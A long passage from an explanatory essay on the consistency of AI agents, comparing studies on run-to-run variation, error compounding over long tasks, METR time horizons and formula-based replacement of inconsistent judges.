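Both agents would get full marks on a test of their reasoning, and their achievement is the same, but only the second is noisy. The first has a matching (G) of only 0.55 despite stating the right rule, because G measures the knowledge that shows up in an agent's actions. A low G can therefore mean that an agent doesn't know a rule, refuses to follow it, or states it but never applies it. Repeated runs would help only the second agent, as with the two refund agents.

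Many of the errors in these experiments are habits, like the first agent's. Gemma2 kept avoiding new buttons, the models in the two-choice game favored the letter A, and GPT-5.4 repeatedly left the same remedy unused across scenarios. A regression can make such habits look like inconsistency, as it did with the lender's agent and politeness. For example, if the better reply is labeled A in half the games and B in the other half, a preference for A looks like inconsistency until the analyst adds the label as a cue.

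Errors can be random even when they are all in the same direction. Haiku misapplied the poker rule in about one decision in nine, almost always by being too cautious. These mistakes are part of its policy if it would repeat them whenever it saw the same hands, but they are lapses, which lower R_s, if it would play those hands correctly on a second attempt. Wang didn't replay the hands, and Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once per scenario, so neither study can show whether a particular error was part of the model's policy or a lapse.

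The grid experiment offers some evidence of lapses. gpt-oss-20b's preferred move changed six times on average as it reasoned, before it settled on one. In 161 of the changes that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of those it correctly answered all six questions about its current situation both before and after the switch. Its preferred move changed while its stated knowledge stayed the same, and it could easily end on a different move if it started again from the same square.

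## Whether larger and newer models are steadier from run to run

Larger models know more. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compared 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Scores for recalling facts from memory rose about twice as fast with size as scores for grammar, vocabulary and meaning.

It is harder to establish whether larger models also act more steadily. Most researchers who study this have measured repeatability rather than R_s. Their results also tend to mix two comparisons. Large and small models that a company releases together differ mostly in size. A new model usually differs from the one it replaces in training data and methods as well, so comparing those two gives weaker evidence about the effect of scale.

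### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The main evidence that steadiness lags behind accuracy comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

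They ran every task five times and measured three kinds of consistency. *Outcome consistency* depends only on whether each run succeeds. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all tasks.

*Trajectory consistency* compares the actions in each pair of runs, both by type and by order. Suppose one run looks up a purchase, checks the policy and issues a refund, while another takes the same actions but checks the policy first. The two runs score 1 for type but 0.33 for order. *Resource consistency* falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs. If each had a standard deviation equal to half its average, the score would be 0.61.

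The overall reliability score is the average of three scores, which measure the agent's consistency, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how well it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months the models span, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. This was partly because most models already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. Confidence became noticeably more realistic in recent models, but consistency improved little. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

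Larger models generally had more realistic confidence, handled disruptions better and broke fewer rules. But smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These results are from the version for the 2026 ICML conference. Readers had found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that preprint may be wrong.

### What outcome consistency rewards

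An agent scores 1 for outcome consistency on a task it always completes or always fails, so an agent that never completed any task would be perfectly consistent. It scores 0 on a task it completes half the time and 0.64 on one it completes 90% of the time.

The measure works well for agents with equal accuracy. Of the two refund agents that were right 80% of the time, the one that didn't know the rule about broken goods would score 1, and the one that slipped on one request in five would score 0.36.

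Outcome consistency is much less useful for comparing models when their accuracy differs. Suppose a small model always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest. A larger model always solves 50, including those 20, solves another 30 half the time, and never solves the last 20. The larger model does at least as well on every task, but its outcome consistency is only 0.70, while the small model's is 1. A model that is improving on a hard task usually solves it only some of the time at first, and until it succeeds half the time, each improvement lowers its consistency score.

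Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. They think this is probably because the models failed those questions every time. Small models could look steady for the same reason.

The formula for outcome consistency in the paper's appendix divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at *any* level of accuracy, although the appendix describes the adjustment as using the largest variance possible at a given level of accuracy. For a model with overall accuracy a, the adjustment as described would divide by a(1 − a) instead. The result would be the correlation between two runs' successes and failures across tasks, which differs from the correlation between their *decisions* in the earlier tables. It would be 1 for the refund agent that repeats its mistakes and 0 for the one that makes mistakes at random.

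The correlation can be misleading too, because an agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would also get 0, although few users would call it unreliable. Neither number can replace examining how success rates vary from task to task.

### More ways to solve a task

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models are less consistent because they have more ways of solving a task. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's online dashboard, presents this explanation as fact and concludes that scaling alone won't make agents reliable.

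More solution paths would explain why larger models vary their actions, but not necessarily why their results vary, since different paths can lead to the same answer. To test this explanation, one could check whether a larger model sometimes fails tasks that a small model always completes. If it does, the larger model is less steady. If it fails only on tasks that the small model never completed, its lower score reflects partial progress. An average over all tasks can't distinguish these cases.

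Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability is just a by-product of capability only at perfect accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can differ in the way the refund agents do, and a fixed set of failures is easier to correct or guard against than one that changes from run to run.

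The formula supports this reply for moderately accurate models. An agent that is right 60% of the time can have an outcome consistency anywhere between 0.04 and 1, so its accuracy barely constrains its consistency. At 95% accuracy, however, consistency can't fall below 0.81. Consistency is therefore distinct from accuracy, but it may still improve as models grow.

### Newer models and larger models

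Differences in sampling settings also complicate the comparison over time. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes random sampling. Models that reason before answering don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults, which normally include sampling. Most of these models are recent, and Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest in the study, doesn't accept a temperature of zero. Some newer models were therefore probably using random sampling while older ones weren't, which would hide some of the newer models' improvement.

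The same problem affects the comparison by size. The three companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so readers have to judge size by name and product tier. Five of the 15 have names that mark them as a company's smaller model, and three of those, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024. Small models could look steadier partly because they are older and ran without sampling.

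*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison because every model in the main analysis ran at a temperature of 1. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times each. The tools always gave the same response to the same request, so any variation came from the model. Yagubyan measured how similar the sequence of tools was from run to run, and how many of the *arguments* (details the agent gives a tool, such as a date or a search term) matched. On average, the tool sequences scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69.

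Four of the models form two pairs from OpenAI, each with a full-size model and a smaller "mini" version.

| Model | Similarity of tool sequence | Similarity of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.92 | 0.81 |

In both pairs the smaller model was slightly steadier, which fits what Rabanser and colleagues found. But at both sizes the newer model was slightly steadier. All of these differences are uncertain, because 19 tasks leave wide margins of error. For the arguments, the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to 0.82 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.70 to 0.92 for its mini version.

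Steadier arguments may not matter much anyway, since their similarity from run to run had no clear relationship with correctness. Many of the differences were harmless, such as searching for "alice" in one run and "Alice" in another. By contrast, 90% of runs were correct in conditions where the tool sequence was very similar from run to run, compared with 61% in the other conditions. The clarity of the user's request made a bigger difference to argument similarity, which scored 0.52 on deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 on clear ones.

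Yagubyan found more agreement on the order of actions than Rabanser and colleagues did, perhaps because Yagubyan's tasks were short. Even the hard ones took only three tool calls on average, which leaves little room to vary the order. Yagubyan's finding that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps is also less surprising with tasks this short.

### Bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers from a model to each question and split its errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The total error is bias² plus variance. They call variance's share of this total *error-incoherence*, which ranges from 0 when the errors are completely systematic to 1 when they are completely inconsistent.

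The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. These models date from 2025, so the results may not carry over to current models.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

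Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its answers scatter less. Suppose that in a larger model bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Total error drops from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance halves, but its share of the error rises from 33% to 50%. Something similar seems to have happened on the hardest questions, where variance fell more slowly than bias.

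When an agent either passes or fails a task, variance's share of its error on that task equals its success rate. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. Dividing the variance by the total gives p. For the refund agent that fails on one request in five, the share is 80%. If the shop halved those failures, the variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.09, but its share of the error would rise to 90%.

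Over a set of tasks, the share is an average of the success rates, weighted most heavily toward the tasks with the most failures. As models improve on an easy set, they soon solve nearly everything, and their remaining errors are mostly on questions they always get wrong, so the share falls. On a hard set, better models begin to solve questions that earlier ones failed every time, so the share rises. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern as model size increased. Their main results on multiple-choice questions used a different measure of error, but squared error gave similar results.

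They also trained their own models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, both bias and variance fell, but bias fell much faster. This is evidence that execution improves with size, but more slowly than knowledge of the goal. The smaller models eventually went off course and stopped making progress, which lowered their variance, much as failing every time raises an agent's outcome consistency.

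Their results on reasoning length are stronger. Variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, on both GPQA and SWE-bench. Since the total error was similar, the longer attempts must have varied more.

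This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may also reason longer when it is uncertain which answer to give. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and variance's share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

In this study, each attempt on GPQA and MMLU used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects how sensitive the model is to those examples rather than how repeatable its answers are.

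Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results on length partly support this, at least for tasks like the ones they tested. Their results on size support it less, because variance can make up a larger share of the error even as accidents become rarer.

### When accuracy and repeatability go together

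*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* asked four models 200 questions ten times each, for a total of 8,000 runs. The more accurate models generally varied less from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 81.5% of the time and averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, while GPT-5 was right 79.6% of the time and averaged 2.4. Llama 3.1 70B was right 73.7% of the time and averaged 4.2 sequences, and Gemini 3 Pro was right 72.2% of the time and averaged 3.2. But the four models come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size or age.

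The same pattern appeared within each model. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used no more than two sequences, but only 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Most of this gap seems to come from difficulty, since hard questions make a model less accurate and less predictable. After the study adjusted for difficulty, the relationship remained fairly strong for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy), became weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and disappeared for Claude.

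The models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. So the most accurate model had the largest share of systematic errors. This matches what Hägele and colleagues saw on easy questions and is the opposite of the trend on hard ones. The 61% is probably too high, because a model that gave a correct answer in the same unexpected wording each time would be marked wrong every time.

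### Three attempts at everyday tasks

The largest of the repeated-run studies, *ShellBench*, includes several models released since the study by Rabanser and colleagues. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip from a folder of messy and conflicting files. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five *harnesses* (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions), for a total of 84,600 attempts.

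*Pass@3* is the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^3* is the chance that all three do. Across all models, 42.9% of single attempts passed, pass@3 was 59.9% and pass^3 was 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model, passed 62.5% of single attempts, with a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, pass@3 would have been 95% and pass^3 only 24%. Its results therefore depended heavily on the task. Two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times.

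These figures let us compare models within a family. Companies don't publish model sizes, but the price of a model's output is a rough guide to its size. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume each model's success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For GPT-6 Astra, the published pass@3 allows a direct calculation, which gives 0.65 and 0.63, close to the estimates.

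| Model | Price per million output tokens | Single attempts passed | All three passed | Outcome consistency | Correlation between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 62.5% | 48.8% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | 58.8% | 46.7% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | 54.7% | 39.1% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
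| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 0.47 | 0.43 |

GPT-6 Luna fails more than four attempts in five, but the measure used by Rabanser and colleagues makes it look steadier than GPT-6 Astra. By the correlation, which adjusts for accuracy, Astra is steadier. That result doesn't depend on assuming a beta distribution, because Luna's published rates rule out a correlation above 0.60. In the other two pairs, the more expensive model is steadier on both measures. Gaps of about 0.1 are not conclusive with only 100 tasks, but they are some evidence against the idea that larger models are less steady.

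Newer models show less of a pattern. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while the share of single attempts that passed fell by almost four points. Between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.58, and the share that passed fell by almost seven points. These models came out within months of each other, so the comparison is weak evidence about longer-term progress.

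Some of the inconsistency may come from the marking. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, marked 90 of the 100 tasks against lists of criteria, and an attempt had to meet every criterion to pass. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they found that the judge had marked as unmet 16 of the 202 criteria they thought the agent had met. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, notes that the judge marked each attempt only once, so the study can't separate the judge's inconsistency from the agent's. If the judge's mistakes are random, all the models are steadier than the table suggests.

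Under the strict marking, a failed attempt also doesn't always indicate a lack of knowledge. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, the agent chose the right restaurant in 828 but passed only 220, and 518 failed only because it didn't name the files. These totals combine all 19 models, so we can't tell from them whether it was more common for a model to omit the files every time, which would make its results perfectly repeatable, or only some of the time.

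## How small execution errors add up over long tasks

Even an agent that makes a mistake on only one step in a hundred has many chances to make one during a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n.

| Accuracy per step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
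|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The length in the last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, whether accuracy rises from 98% to 99% or from 99.8% to 99.9%. The second improvement would be barely visible in a test of single steps, but a test of long tasks could show both clearly.

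The same arithmetic suggests how run-to-run consistency scores could stay flat while agents become steadier. An agent's results are least predictable on tasks that it completes between 10% and 90% of the time. For an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, those tasks are between about 10 and 229 steps long. At 99.9%, they are between about 105 and 2,301 steps long. If researchers switch to longer tasks as agents improve, the agents will look about as inconsistent as before, even though they make a tenth as many mistakes per step.

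An agent's success rate can fall as tasks get longer whether it lacks knowledge or applies it inconsistently. For example, the shop's two refund agents would each get every decision right in about half of random batches of three requests, although one lacks a rule and the other makes random mistakes. To test execution alone, researchers have to give the agent all the knowledge it needs.

### Keeping a running total

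In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from knowledge and planning, using a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and then 57. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

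The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, none of which could reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models in each family completed more turns before making a mistake, and the improvement did not appear to shrink as size increased. The trend also held at temperature zero, and when the models could reason and received ten words per turn.

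This is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis that scaling doesn't improve execution. The models within a family differ mainly in size, and knowing more about the world can't help a model with a made-up dictionary.

The first turn is a weaker test of knowledge than it appears, because the total starts at zero and the model doesn't have to do any addition. But Sinha and colleagues also tested lookup and addition separately, and models did both almost perfectly over many turns. When they gave models the numbers directly and asked only for a running total, accuracy declined slowly. The models mainly had trouble keeping track of the total while also looking up the numbers.

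Larger models' advantage may come partly from formatting. Smaller models broke the formatting rules more often, and those answers counted as mistakes. Qwen3-8B, for example, tended to write out the whole addition when only the total was allowed.

It is also hard to say how much steadier the larger models are, because the answer depends on the measure used. A model that gets through 15 turns half the time has an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, and one that gets through 30 turns half the time has about 97.7%. Accuracy per turn rises by about two percentage points, while the number of turns doubles.

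Reasoning made a much bigger difference than size. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, couldn't manage more than six words. Among models that reasoned first, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the error rate is constant, Gemini made about one mistake in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,800. Those step accuracies, 99.8% and 99.99%, would be hard to tell apart in a short test. The models come from different companies, so this comparison reveals little about the effect of size.

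### Past mistakes lead to new ones

The formula p^n assumes that accuracy per step stays constant. In the running-total task, this accuracy fell as runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model changed its previous total by the right amount, whether or not that total was correct.

The model may do worse because the conversation is longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these two likely causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100.

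Both explanations were right. When the history contained no errors, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but this loss was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. When the history contained more errors, accuracy fell further, and larger model size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what precedes it, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

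Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B got through fewer than 15 turns, though. A run counted as failed at the first mistake, and until then the history contained no errors to imitate. The effect matters in tasks where an agent could otherwise recover from a mistake, because it makes the steps that follow less reliable.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't do worse after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewarded right answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. Ordinary Gemma3 models still did worse after earlier mistakes, even when prompted to think step by step.

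To look for the effect outside arithmetic, the researchers read failed runs, annotated by other researchers, from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be imitating its own history or may have had the wrong idea from the beginning.

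### Repeating a call that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines one form of this problem. When an agent makes a faulty tool call, most software adds both the call and the error message to the conversation, on the assumption that the model will read the message and try something else. Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write the same faulty call before and after it saw that record.

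The study tested six small models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with 12 tools. For all six, the record of a failed call made the same call more likely. The faulty call's probability, measured against three alternatives, one of them correct, rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. Most of the effect remained, so it came mainly from the presence of the call's text, which the model tended to copy. The next table shows the two parts of the effect for the three models in the SmolLM2 family. The unit is the *nat*, and each nat multiplies the probability of repeating the call by about 2.7. (The totals are large because they add up over all the tokens in a call.)

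| Parameters | Effect of the call's text | Added effect of the error message | Most likely next action repeats the call exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | +21.7 | +2.2 | 43% |
| 360 million | +16.1 | +2.5 | 41% |
| 1.7 billion | +11.7 | +2.2 | 27% |

The effect of error messages was slightly positive in all three models, whereas a useful error message would have a negative effect. The effect didn't improve with model size, while the tendency to copy fell by almost half. If scaling improved knowledge but not execution, we'd expect the opposite.

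This reversal supports only limited conclusions, because the models are tiny by current standards and the table measures how the message affects the next action, not whether the model understands it. In a second setting, where the models repaired short programs, the error message pushed them slightly away from the faulty version, but their tendency to copy that version was much stronger. Gumaan also warns against extrapolating. A line fitted to all six models puts the point where the harm disappears at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion.

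Removing old mistakes from the conversation helped in the running-total task, where accuracy improved when the model was given only the most recent turns, but it did harm in Gumaan's office. When a model with half a billion parameters worked freely on 24 tasks there, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting each failed call raised that share to 80%. The model always chose its most likely action, so restoring the conversation to its earlier state produced the same faulty call again. In the running-total task, each turn brought a new word, so the model was never in the same situation twice.

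### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its *80% time horizon* as the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR normally runs each one six times.

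If newer models knew more but applied their knowledge no more consistently, we might expect the 50% horizon to grow faster than the 80% horizon. The table's figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdko. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026, and use a larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
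| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

The ratio seems to be growing, but the evidence for this is poor. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the ratio depends only on how steeply that curve falls (METR, 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method (METR, 2026). Shortly afterwards, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide that the ratio is almost meaningless.

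Giving each model its own slope may not be worthwhile. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. A version with one shared slope predicted held-out results better than one with separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. On METR's type of curve, a shared slope means that every model has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% time horizons. METR also describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. So the data give little reason to think that newer models have fallen behind in steadiness, although they can't rule out a modest change.

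The ratio is also an imperfect measure of steadiness because it depends on the tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate at this length therefore comes largely from differences between tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's overall rate did on ShellBench. Even a perfectly repeatable agent could have a wide ratio if the time a task takes a person poorly predicted how hard it is for the agent.

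After expanding its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

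METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long.

### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model to explain METR's early results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as in p^n, and each agent's half-life is its 50% horizon. Doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate, so if the model is right, newer agents have become more consistent very quickly.

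If T is an agent's 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × T. The 50% horizon should therefore be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent. A constant ratio agrees with METR's finding that the two horizons follow similar trends, but the measured ratios are higher than 3.1. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and METR measured 25 minutes.

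Nguyen and Fithian provide further evidence against the simplest version. They let the data determine how the difficulty of METR's tasks rises with the time humans need to complete them, and found that it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. In Ord's model, success should fall sharply over that range, from 95% on two-minute tasks to 50% on half-hour ones for an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes.

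METR's ratios fit better with a looser assumption, that the failure rate per step is constant within a task but varies between tasks of the same length. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of success per step on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 23 steps and to 50% at about 111, a ratio of 4.8. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard half. By 111 steps the agent has failed most of those hard tasks, so the overall rate falls more slowly.

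The choice of statistical model matters most when failure has serious consequences. For GPT-5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while extending METR's curve with a ratio of 5.5 gives about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

### When errors are not independent

An agent's success on long tasks depends on how its errors are distributed across runs, as well as on its accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy per step, independent errors leave 37% of 100-step runs without a mistake. If the same number of errors all fell in 2% of the runs, affecting half the steps in each, the other 98% of runs would be perfect. When one mistake is enough to ruin a task, clustered errors therefore ruin fewer runs than the formula p^n predicts, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps, but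 the runs that fail contain many more errors.

Retries help less when errors cluster. Yang's analysis of software repair attempts, cited by Gumaan, estimated that errors were about seven times as likely when the conversation still contained a failed attempt. Treating the attempts as independent overestimated by 17 percentage points the chance that at least one of three would succeed.

Errors can also be correlated across separate answers to the same question. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times and took the majority answer. If each answer had a small, independent chance of error, the vote would have removed nearly all the mistakes, but it helped only slightly. The model seems to have repeated many of its mistakes when given the same conversation again. These were execution failures, since the model could look up numbers and add them,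 but repeating the turn would reveal few of them.

Most real tasks also allow an agent to correct its mistakes. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests, find it and fix it. If an agent with an error rate of 1% per step catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the task length it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Some long jobs consist of separate pieces, so a mistake spoils only one of them. METR does not count such jobs as long tasks, and treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

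Checking earlier work makes the conversation longer and can itself go wrong. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn, Gemma3 models did better at first but then ran out of context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

An agent's own checks don't catch mistakes caused by gaps in its knowledge. Suppose that half of an agent's 1% error rate comes from lapses and half from a rule it has wrong. If it catches 90% of the lapses but none of the other mistakes, its error rate falls only to 0.55%. The task length it completes half the time then rises to about 126 steps, compared with 693 if it caught 90% of all its mistakes.

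## Removing inconsistency: models of the judge, repeated runs and fixed code

One way to stop a judge from applying a rule unevenly is to replace the judge with a formula that applies the same rule. An analyst fits the formula to the judge's past judgments, then uses its predictions instead of asking the judge again. Psychologists call this *bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. The analyst doesn't need to know the outcomes or remove the judge's mistakes. The formula is usually more accurate than the judge it copies.

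Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted to a judge's ratings is more accurate than the judge. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses of neurosis or psychosis. On average, the ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the formulas' predictions at 0.31. The gain was small, but the formula was more accurate for 25 of the 29 psychologists, and none of the other four beat their formula by a meaningful amount.

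Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction add random error to the ratings, and a regression averages most of it out. This can work well for the refund agent that slips on one request in five. A formula fitted to a large batch of its decisions, with lateness and breakage as the cues, gives on-time requests a score of 0.71 if the goods are intact and 0.97 if they are broken. Late requests score 0.37 if the goods are intact and 0.63 if they are broken. If the shop refunds every request that scores above 0.5, it gets every decision right, while the agent gets 80% right. The agent that doesn't know the rule about broken goods gains nothing, because its formula is "refuse anything late".

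Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an admissions committee whose ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the same students, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that the method improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that three studies found the method improved companies' production decisions. In the meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, the formulas averaged 0.64 and the people 0.55.

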